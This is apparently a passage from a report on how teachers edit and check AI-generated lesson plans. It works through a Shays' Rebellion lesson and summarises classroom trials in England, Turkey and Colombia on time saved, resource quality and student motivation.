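Next, the teacher looks for sources and finds two. In January 1786 the town of Greenwich sent the legislature a petition complaining of taxes and lawsuits over debts, and that November the legislature defended its policies in an address to the people. These documents cover the farmers and the officials but not the farmers' creditors. Many shopkeepers who had given farmers credit were themselves in debt to merchants, so relief for one family could ruin another. That could change a student's decision, so the teacher adds two sentences about the shopkeepers' debts to the slides.

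Other additions are harder to judge. Moses Sash, a Black veteran of the Revolution, joined the rebels, while Prince Hall, a leader of Boston's Black community, offered the governor men to help suppress the rebellion. Both belong in the main activity of a lesson on who took part and why, but they have less bearing on whether the legislature should have granted relief. This teacher saves them for another day, though including them would also be reasonable.

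Fitting the lesson to the class mostly means making the documents readable. The teacher cuts each one to about 120 words, keeps the original wording, and explains a few old terms in the margin. Local detail can also help. *Analyzing the effect of ChatGPT on lesson plan development* (Edraga, 2026) includes two outlines for a Filipino lesson on adjectives. The AI-generated outline opens with a picture of a park, while a student teacher's outline opens with a photo of the market in the students' neighborhood. A class in western Massachusetts might like to know that Greenwich now lies under the Quabbin Reservoir.

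Finally, the teacher answers every question using only what students will have in front of them. The question about where the two documents disagree takes seconds to answer, because a slide headed "Why did it happen?" already lists both explanations. The teacher moves the slide to after the comparison. Neither the slide nor the question was faulty by itself, so the teacher would have missed the problem by checking them separately.

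Students spend 35 of the edited lesson's 45 minutes on higher-order thinking, compared with none of the 60 minutes in class that the draft planned. A teacher with only 16 minutes for editing could make some of this improvement by fixing the goal, deleting the role play, bringing the editorial into class and correcting the slides. Students would then have to argue from the handout, which is weaker than arguing from two documents but better than acting out a card.

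### When to discard the draft

Fifty minutes is a long time to spend on a plan that took seconds to generate. Only some slides, a quiz and the idea for an editorial remain from this draft. A teacher who already had the goal and the two documents might have planned the lesson just as quickly without it.

It makes sense to discard a draft if none of its tasks, including the extensions, suits the goal, or if a false idea runs through the whole lesson. If the constructed plan had presented the rebellion as a revolt against Congress throughout, the slides, handout, role cards and quiz would all have needed rewriting. A teacher should also discard a draft if they can't check its central claims or ask a colleague about them, or if a trusted lesson on the same goal is available. It helps to set a time limit before starting, because a bad draft is harder to abandon after half an hour's work.

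### What teachers change in practice

Most teachers appear to change very little in AI-generated drafts, judging by logs of their edits. Shiksha Copilot's curators reviewed 7,744 sections of English-language lesson plans and changed 314 of them, or 4.1%. About 71% of these edits affected only formatting, so curators changed the content of roughly 1.2% of the sections. A common reason for edits was wrong answer options in multiple-choice questions.

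The edit rate was low partly because the tool worked from the textbook and objectives that curators had already corrected. It also depended on who was checking. Some curators changed nothing and one changed 16.7% of sections, and the variation between curators was nearly four times the variation between subjects. Social science had the lowest edit rate, at 0.82%. Those plans may have been better, but curators may also have missed more of their faults, since the log records only what someone noticed and a one-sided account or an undemanding question is much easier to overlook than a wrong quiz answer.

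The same project had very different results for translations. Curators changed 94.4% of the sections in 26 plans that software had translated into Kannada, the state's main language. Nearly all of these edits corrected the language. For example, one translation used a word for eyeglasses in a lesson about mirrors. So reviewers will edit heavily when almost every sentence has obvious faults.

The curated plans then went to teachers, who edited only 85 of the 5,542 copies they made (1.5%). But in interviews, experienced teachers said they adapted plans in their heads, using ideas from training, colleagues and WhatsApp groups. One said that a lesson takes 10 to 15 class periods, while the plan on file is a single page. Newer teachers followed the written plans more closely. Curators disliked the frequent treasure hunts and matching exercises, but teachers generally didn't mind them because they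 felt comfortable changing the activities.

In the Turkish trial, the median conversation with the AI tool had two prompts. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a commentary on the trial, notes that this figure doesn't necessarily reflect any revising teachers did outside the tool.

Teachers also pass on most AI-written feedback unchanged. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 drafts of comments on students' short answers. The 117 teachers accepted 77.8% of the drafts as written, and 57 of them never edited any. Some of those 57 had little chance to, because a few teachers handled far more messages than the rest. The feedback went straight to students, so teachers couldn't adapt a draft in their heads instead of editing it.

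Teachers' edits shortened the comments from 48 words to 41 on average, and teachers often replaced an explanation with a short correction. Students may well find the shorter comments easier to use, but Borchers and colleagues didn't measure what students learned from them. Editing can remove useful content as well as faults, so a teacher who shortens a discussion question to save time should check that it still requires students to give a reason.

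Trust and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Schroeder and colleagues, which found that teachers had similar priorities when they adapted lessons from the internet. They mostly changed the materials to suit students' needs, abilities and interests, and did less to improve the quality or diversity of the content. If teachers treat AI drafts the same way, they will fit the lesson to the class without being told to, but are more likely to skip edits to the goal, the tasks and the perspectives. That is a practical reason to make those edits first.

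Teachers' accounts are more reassuring than the logs. Ten of the educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* had noticed a hallucination themselves, and many used AI only for material they could review before students saw it. One said "we always double check". But teachers who double-check facts may still miss a shallow activity. Those who agree to an interview about the harms of AI may also be unusually careful.

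### Whether polished drafts get less scrutiny

Neat, confident writing could make people check less. Students interviewed for *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) described false answers as "convincing", "specific" and "logical", and the researchers link this style to students accepting the answers without checking. In *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), a training course for schools in England, Merve Lapus of the nonprofit Common Sense Media worries that people who get good results most of the time will become comfortable and stop checking.

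A more polished lesson plan is not always a better one. Edraga randomly assigned 16 student teachers in the Philippines to plan a lesson with or without ChatGPT, and three experts rated the plans without knowing which ones had been made with it. On a 5-point scale, the ChatGPT group scored higher on organization (4.6 against 4.2) and depth of content (4.7 against 4.3). The group without ChatGPT scored higher on creativity (4.5 against 4.1), and the two were about equal on fit with the curriculum. With eight people in each group, one or two strong planners could have produced much of the difference.

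None of this shows directly that polish reduces scrutiny. A direct test would give one group of teachers a tidy plan and another group a rough plan with the same faults, then count the faults each group found. A teacher can copy the questions into a blank document to judge them without the headings and formatting. This takes a minute and makes it easier to spot questions that ask for the same thing.

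### The knowledge that editing requires

A teacher who has never studied Shays' Rebellion could still delete the role play and might notice that Congress couldn't have set the taxes. They probably wouldn't suspect the slide about the US Army, and would have trouble choosing two documents that disagree in a useful way. The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023) describes the general problem that people can check a result only against knowledge they already have.

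Some training in a subject isn't always enough to catch false content. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* reports that medical trainees detected hallucinations with 55% accuracy, falling to 44.2% in complex clinical material. If half the items had contained a hallucination, they could have scored about 50% by guessing. New teachers would probably do better on an eighth-grade civics lesson plan, since the subject is easier than medicine, but they also have to spot plausible errors in material they're still learning.

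*The Classroom AI Reality Check* applies this argument to policy, which it says shouldn't assume an expert user. A teacher who understands the curriculum and how students learn could probably use AI to produce a much better lesson than they could alone, but the typical teacher may not have that knowledge. This may be too pessimistic about the typical teacher, but the argument is stronger for beginners, who also followed Shiksha Copilot's plans most closely.

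One of that project's curators was more hopeful. The curator said "an expert teacher is definitely required" to choose learning outcomes, but an ordinary teacher could spot the two or three small things that needed changing in the plan itself. If that's right, a new teacher should ask an experienced colleague to look at the goal and the main question before generating anything. That takes a few minutes, while reviewing a finished plan could take half an hour. But the curator was describing plans based on a textbook and corrected objectives, so an ordinary chatbot's draft would need a closer look.

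### Planning as a way of learning to teach

Editing a draft may also teach a beginner less than writing a plan. A new teacher who plans the lesson on Shays' Rebellion from scratch has to find out who set the taxes, decide what students should argue about, and predict where they will get stuck. *Preservice Teachers’ Pedagogical Agency in the Remixing of AI Generated Lesson Plans*, a conference poster from April 2026, explains that student teachers write plans to learn how to combine knowledge of their subject with sound teaching. Long before chatbots, some school authorities in Karnataka required handwritten plans because they believed that writing by hand made teachers engage with the content instead of passing around copies.

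*The Classroom AI Reality Check* quotes the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner, who argues that people lose skills when they hand over the practice that maintains them. This is plausible for lesson planning, but there is little direct evidence. *Integrating AI tools into preservice mathematics teacher education* (Alreiahi and Alrwaished, 2025) notes that few studies have examined how AI-generated plans affect student teachers' planning skills.

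In one experiment, however, using ChatGPT did not leave teachers dependent on it. Torki, Rahimi Esfahani and Kiyoumarsi (2025), in *AI-Assisted Lesson Planning and Teacher Development*, randomly assigned 42 English teachers at private language institutes in Iran either to training in planning with ChatGPT or to planning as usual. Everyone then wrote a final plan without ChatGPT. The trained group improved substantially more in critical thinking, creativity and the quality of their plans.

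The training included writing structured prompts, analyzing the results and revising them repeatedly. The other group received no comparable training, so the practice in analyzing and revising plans may have helped more than the chatbot did. The teachers had two to fifteen years' experience, and all had taken a course in lesson planning. The result is good evidence that experienced teachers can learn from working critically with drafts, but it doesn't show what happens to beginners who accept them as they are.

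The strongest argument for starting from a draft is that it frees time for more important work. Teachers in Karnataka had been spending 45 to 90 minutes on each plan they had to file with the authorities, and most could produce one with Shiksha Copilot in under 15 minutes. A mathematics teacher with 17 years' experience complained that before this, "All the time goes into writing lesson plans", which left none for preparing the actual class. Much of this writing was paperwork. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues quote another teacher who had been submitting the same plans every year just for the record, so teachers lose very little practice in planning when a machine writes them.

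The two arguments therefore apply to different kinds of work. Having a chatbot lay out a worksheet in seconds gives an experienced teacher time to find a better document, but beginners who get the goal and the main question from a chatbot skip the part of planning they would learn the most from. Beginners could reasonably write the goal and question themselves, along with the shortest answer that would earn full marks, before asking for a draft. They could then check the draft against their notes. No study has tested this routine, but it adds only a few minutes.

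### Who answers for checking

In England, the Department for Education's 2023 policy paper, last updated in August 2025, makes the person who produces a document and their organization professionally responsible for its quality and content, whatever tools they used. The Education Hub's *AI in schools and colleges* (2025), a government blog post, also states that final responsibility always rests with teachers and their school or college. In Scotland, guidance from the teaching council (GTCS), *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, states that AI should not replace a teacher's professional judgment.

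England's training course from May 2026 says staff must check AI output for accuracy, bias and appropriateness, and adapt it to their purpose. Anyone who makes resources outside their usual area should have a subject expert check them. The course also warns that a chatbot may recommend teaching to learning styles.

This advice covers errors better than it covers weak tasks. If a teacher corrected the two false slides and the quiz question, the constructed draft would be accurate and inoffensive, and the teacher could easily approve it as appropriate for eighth graders. Students would still spend the hour recalling, explaining and acting out what they had been given. Schools that want teachers to look for this problem would have to add a check on the level of thinking the tasks require.

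The course also presents Aila, Oak National Academy's lesson assistant, as a way to spend less time reviewing and adapting materials. Aila may save time, because a plan built on checked lessons should contain fewer errors. But a teacher who uses it is just as responsible for the result as one who uses ChatGPT.

Schools share the responsibility, so they also have a reason to give teachers time for checking. Teachers in a large history department can easily follow the advice to consult a subject expert, but in a small school the history teacher may be the only person who knows the subject. That school would need an arrangement with a neighboring school, or a set of trusted lessons for the topics that nobody on its staff can check.

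## What classroom trials found about time, quality and learning

Schools can more easily give teachers time for checking if AI saves time elsewhere. In two English trials, science teachers saved about 25 minutes a week with ChatGPT, and primary teachers saved about 49 with Aila. Neither trial measured what students learned. A Turkish trial did, and found that students whose teachers had an AI tool were less motivated and, in some classes, had lower exam results. All three trials assigned the tool at random, so the groups should have differed at the start only by chance.

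### Minutes saved in two English trials

The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) evaluated both English trials for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in schools. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports the first, which covered science lessons for students aged 11 to 13. The researchers asked teachers in half of the schools to use ChatGPT and gave them an online guide to using it well. They asked teachers in the other half to avoid generative AI. Teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary, and the comparison covers weeks six to ten, after the ChatGPT group had had time to get used to the tool.

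The second trial tested Aila, Oak National Academy's lesson assistant, with teachers of 7- to 11-year-olds. The Education Endowment Foundation published the results in October 2026 in *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*.

| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 259 in 68 secondary schools | 464 in 108 primary schools |
| Period | Ten weeks, summer 2024 | Ten weeks, autumn 2025 |
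| Preparation counted | Science for two year groups | All subjects |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI tool except Aila |
| Weekly preparation with the tool | 56.2 minutes | About 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Weekly preparation without it | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Saving | 25 minutes (31%) | 49 minutes (24%) |
| Share of lessons prepared with the tool | About a third | About 7% |

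Teachers in the second comparison group were free to use ChatGPT, so both groups may already have been saving time with other tools. The percentages therefore don't show that ChatGPT saves more time than Aila.

Both savings are surprisingly large for so few lessons. A third of the science teachers' usual 81.5 minutes is 27 minutes, so saving 25 minutes on those lessons alone would mean that preparing them took almost no time. For Aila, 7% of 199 minutes is 14 minutes, but teachers saved 49.

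Teachers may have used the tools for the lessons that needed the most preparation. A primary teacher with 25 lessons a week would use Aila for just under two of them, and would have to save about 28 minutes on each to account for the reported saving. That is plausible if a new lesson takes 45 minutes to plan and most of the others are reused from last year. But the teachers kept their own records and knew which group they were in, so some may have recorded less time because they expected AI to help. The Aila group may also have used other AI tools more. The foundation gives both trials its "high" security rating, and teachers who used Aila more often saved more time, so there was probably a real saving, though its exact size is less certain.

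Saving time on preparation doesn't necessarily shorten the working week. Roy and colleagues found that teachers typically spent the time they saved on other planning or teaching tasks, or reduced their overall workload. In a survey reported in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026), half of teachers thought AI had cut their workload, but only a third thought it had cut their hours. One in ten said it had added to their work.

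### Who used the tools and who saved the most time

Use declined over the ten weeks in both trials. In the Aila group, 81% of teachers tried the tool at least once, but many preferred other AI tools. Aila mainly builds lessons from scratch, whereas teachers often have an old plan to adapt. Tes' *Oak’s AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026) reports that newer teachers were more likely than experienced ones to create lesson plans with Aila.

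The time savings followed a similar pattern and were greatest for teachers who were new to the profession, less confident in their knowledge of the subject or of teaching, or more confident with technology. In the science trial, teachers who were unsure of the subject also saved more time. Poet and Aston point out in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that checking the output may be more work for these teachers. Some of their extra saving could therefore come from checking they didn't do, but neither trial reports how long teachers spent on checking.

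Science teachers mostly used ChatGPT for one or two parts of a lesson, such as a quiz or an idea for an activity. In the final survey, 75% of respondents said it had improved their lesson planning, but only 35% said it had helped them engage their students. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT* reports that only 68 of the 129 teachers in the ChatGPT group, about half, answered the survey. Teachers who had stopped using ChatGPT may have been less likely to reply.

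Opinions of Aila were cooler. Fewer than one in five teachers felt that it had meaningfully influenced their teaching and planning.

### What the quality comparisons could detect

In the science trial, a panel of science teachers ranked lesson resources without knowing what the project was about. The researchers found no difference in quality between the two groups' resources. Poet and Aston advise some caution because they received fewer resources than they had hoped and teachers chose which ones to send. If teachers in both groups sent their best work, the comparison would not show a rise in the number of bad worksheets.

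The Aila trial also planned to use an independent panel whose members would not know whether AI had helped to create a lesson plan, according to Schools Week's *Schools wanted for AI lesson planning trial*. The Education Endowment Foundation reports that resources from the Aila group were no worse than those from the comparison group.

These results are reassuring about giving teachers access to a tool, but they are weaker evidence about the materials it produces. Teachers in the Aila group used it for only about 7% of their lessons. If the resources they shared were typical of their teaching, more than nine in ten were made without Aila. Even clearly worse Aila resources would hardly have changed the group's average. The science trial has the same problem, though less severely, because its teachers used ChatGPT for about a third of their lessons.

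Many teachers also adapted Aila's output before using it, so the panel was not judging Aila's work alone. Like the scores that Kessner and Kaka's raters gave ChatGPT's plans, an overall ranking may favor a clear worksheet over a messy one that makes students think harder. To find out whether AI changes how much thinking tasks require, researchers would have to rate each task on a scale such as the Task Analysis Guide.

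### Lower motivation in Turkish schools

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (June 2026), Sungu, Lira and Duckworth measured the effect on students. Their trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 at 14 middle and high schools in a private chain in Turkey. They randomly assigned whole subject departments because teachers in the same department often share materials.

Some departments carried on as usual. Others received a teaching assistant based on GPT-4o and an hour of training. The assistant drew on a database of materials from the official curriculum and had preset options for jobs such as planning, writing exams and correcting misconceptions. A third group received the same tool plus weekly emails showing how much they had used it.

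The analysis covers 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 85 departments. Accounts of the trial also give a figure of more than 14,000 students, which counts each student once per course, or about five times.

Students whose teachers had the tool rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Overall, their intrinsic motivation, or wish to do something for its own sake, was 0.11 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Exam results did not change significantly on average, but students of lower-performing teachers scored 0.129 standard deviations lower and were 0.183 standard deviations less confident. Kirschner notes in *Efficient ≠ Good* that students of stronger teachers suffered no statistically reliable harm and may have gained slightly.

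A standard deviation measures how spread out a set of scores is. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students are within one standard deviation of the average. An effect of *d* standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to this percentile:

100 × Φ(*d*)

where Φ(*d*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *d*.

| Result | Change in standard deviations | New position of a student who was at the 50th percentile |
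|---|---|---|
| Motivation, all students | −0.11 | 46th percentile |
| Achievement, students of lower-performing teachers | −0.129 | 45th percentile |
| Confidence, students of lower-performing teachers | −0.183 | 43rd percentile |

The drop in motivation of 0.129 standard deviations equals about two points on an exam with a standard deviation of 15. It is too small to notice in a single student. If one student were picked at random from each group, the student whose teacher had the tool would be the more motivated about 47% of the time, compared with 50% if the tool had no effect. But average motivation fell after only ten weeks and across whole departments, so a school has reason to take the drop seriously.

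About 66% of the conversations in the tool's logs produced materials such as lecture notes, homework, exams and syllabuses, while only 16% involved instructional support, such as adapting work for different students or dealing with a misconception. Sungu and colleagues conclude from the median of two prompts that teachers usually accepted the output with minimal revision, though the logs couldn't record changes made outside the tool. Using only two prompts doesn't necessarily lead to poor material. The science teachers in England also rarely refined their prompts, and the panel found their resources as good as the other teachers'.

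### What the Turkish trial can't show

The trial showed that giving teachers the tool lowered students' motivation, but not what changed in the classroom. The researchers neither observed lessons nor analyzed the materials, as Barshay (2026) points out in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, so the trial can't establish whether shallow AI-generated worksheets bored the students.

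The trial also let teachers in the comparison group use any other AI tool, so it didn't compare teaching with and without AI. Sungu thinks it may understate the risks of relying on AI, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, a reprint of Barshay's article. That would be true if AI use itself caused the harm. But if this particular tool was worse than the chatbots teachers would have chosen themselves, the result is better evidence about the tool than about AI in general.

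Many exam scores were bunched near the top (a ceiling effect). A student who would get full marks either way can't show a gain or a small loss, so the lack of an average effect is weaker evidence of no harm than it seems. The ceiling could also help explain why the losses appeared under lower-performing teachers. Their students had lower marks already, so a small loss was more likely to show. If AI did the same slight harm in every class, the exams might have detected it only in theirs.

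The researchers classed teachers as "lower-performing" by comparing their classes' earlier results with those of other teachers in the same department. With 193 teachers in 85 departments, that often means being the weaker of two or three colleagues. A class may also have low marks because of its students rather than its teacher. Perhaps the tool's materials suited average students and were too hard for weaker ones, even when the teacher was good.

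Finally, the researchers didn't measure motivation or confidence before the trial. Random assignment makes a large initial difference between the groups unlikely, but the relevant sample size is 85 departments, not 2,816 students, so a chance difference is more likely than the student count suggests.

### Rival explanations for the lower motivation

Sungu suggests that teachers may have used AI output that wasn't good enough without editing it, and that they may have lost their "personal voice", making even technically sound material uniform and a bit boring. Kirschner adds that students may not invest in materials if they sense that their teacher hasn't thought them through. Nobody has tested any of these explanations in the Turkish schools. The third and fifth rows below build on his argument and the usage logs.

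| Explanation | What would have happened | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor materials | Tasks became easier, more repetitive or less accurate | Have raters judge materials from both groups without knowing their origin |
| Lost personal voice | Generic examples replaced the teacher's own stories and jokes | Compare AI lessons with versions the teacher has rewritten |
| Less preparation | Teachers explained lessons less well because they hadn't worked them out | Observe teachers using good plans written by a colleague |
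| Suspicion of AI | Students made less effort because they thought the teacher had | Give students the same worksheet with different stated authors |
| More assignments | Teachers set more homework and tests because these took no time to write | Count the assignments in both groups |
| Chance | Motivation already differed before the trial | Measure it at the start |

The explanations lead to different advice. If the materials were poor, better prompts and careful editing should help. If teachers were less prepared, even a perfect worksheet could have the same effect, and so could one downloaded from Teachers Pay Teachers. Those teachers would do better to work through the lesson as a student than to ask for another draft. If students had too much homework, the remedy is to set less.

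In the trial, motivation dropped more among students whose teachers had already been heavier AI users. This is slightly puzzling, because heavy users in the comparison group could keep using their usual chatbots, which should have made the two groups more alike. The convenience of the tool may have led heavy users to hand over even more of their work. That would fit equally well with poor materials, the loss of the teacher's voice or weaker preparation as the reason for the drop.

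The pattern among lower-performing teachers is also ambiguous. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged. Shiksha Copilot's curators did vary widely in how much they edited, but the Turkish researchers would need the lesson materials to confirm that weaker teachers edited less. The ceiling in the exams is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference.

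Teachers didn't reliably notice a problem. On average, the trial didn't change their beliefs about whether AI helps or harms learning. Teachers who had used AI more before the trial became more pessimistic, while those who had used it less became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that people are impressed by AI at first and notice its drawbacks later. Alternatively, the two groups may have moved toward a similar opinion because they used the same tool.

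Sungu and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, economists' term for when one person acts on another's behalf but doesn't bear the same consequences. A teacher who accepts a quick worksheet gets a free evening, while any harm falls on students, so the teacher's own satisfaction with AI is a poor test of whether it is working. Asking students every few weeks how interesting they find the lessons would take five minutes and would measure something closer to the outcome that fell in Turkey.

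### Better results in Bogotá

By contrast, a trial in Colombia has found gains in mathematics scores. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026), in *Complementing Teachers*, are testing an AI lesson-planning platform called ShaIA with mathematics teachers in low-income public schools in Bogotá. The platform recommends ways to teach students with different needs in the same class, and teachers also receive training. After about three months, scores were around 0.2 standard deviations higher in schools with the platform, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The gains were mostly in probability and statistics and in problem solving.

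A second analysis, which compares similar schools, gives an effect of about 0.4. It depends on very few schools, and the researchers treat it only as a check on the first result.

Both figures are provisional. The trial includes 158 schools, but these results come from 29 that the researchers didn't choose at random. Participation was voluntary, and some schools meant for the comparison group received the platform after others dropped out. The 29 schools resemble the rest on many measured characteristics, but they could still differ in other ways, such as the principal's enthusiasm. The researchers scheduled the final tests to take place before December 2026.

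If the gains hold up, they will show that AI planning tools don't always harm learning, but the reason the results differed from those in Turkey will remain unclear. The Bogotá platform concentrates on adapting lessons to different students, which was only a small share of what the Turkish teachers did with their tool. The Bogotá trial also involved one subject, poorer students and public schools, and any of these could matter. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales expect the platform to help less effective teachers in particular, the group whose students lost ground in Turkey. The trial's final results could test that prediction.

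### Guidance, curriculum materials and what the trials measured

None of the trials shows whether guidance makes AI safer to use. Each gave teachers some help: an hour of training in Turkey, an online guide for the science teachers, and a fixed sequence of steps built into Aila. Science teachers who used ChatGPT for more lessons and scored well on a quiz about using it spent less time on preparation. But they may already have been good with technology, so the guide may not be the reason they spent less time.

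Two further trials will vary the guidance teachers receive. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes one in English colleges, where some departments will receive a short guide to Copilot from February 2027 and others will carry on as usual, with whatever AI they already use. The AEA RCT Registry's *Gen AI Platform for Teachers* describes another, in which every teacher gets the same platform but only some receive prompting advice, good examples and reminders to check the output. The second design better isolates the effect of guidance because all the teachers have the same tool.

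Basing an AI tool on curriculum materials doesn't seem to be enough to prevent harm. The Turkish tool drew on the official curriculum, and motivation still fell. Curriculum text can still improve warm-up tasks and science readings, as the earlier finding suggests, but a well-aligned worksheet can be dull or badly taught. Aila also draws on curriculum materials, but its trial can't show how much they contributed. Although teachers in the comparison group could use general-purpose chatbots, the researchers compared all the teachers in each group, including those who hardly used AI.

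The trials differ most clearly in what researchers measured, which was teachers' time and the quality of resources in England, and students' motivation, confidence and exam results in Turkey. The findings could all be true of the same lesson, if a teacher saves half an hour on a worksheet that a panel judges to be good but the class finds less interesting. Becky Francis, the head of the Education Endowment Foundation, said the trials in England showed that AI can save preparation time "without harming quality". This refers to the quality of resources, so it is not a finding about learning.

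New and less confident teachers saved the most time in England, while students of lower-performing teachers lost the most in Turkey. These groups are not the same, since a new teacher can be very good and an experienced one can be weak. But teachers who belong to both could be saving time they would otherwise have spent working out how to explain the subject. Until a trial measures both effects, that possibility is another reason for new teachers to settle the main question with an experienced colleague before asking AI for a draft.

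Sungu's own experience suggests that careful use may save less time than the English figures indicate. He uses AI to make interactive games and polls for his university classes. He told Barshay that the output "just looks great" until he finds examples and numbers that don't make sense. By the time he has fixed them, he has spent as long as he would have without AI.
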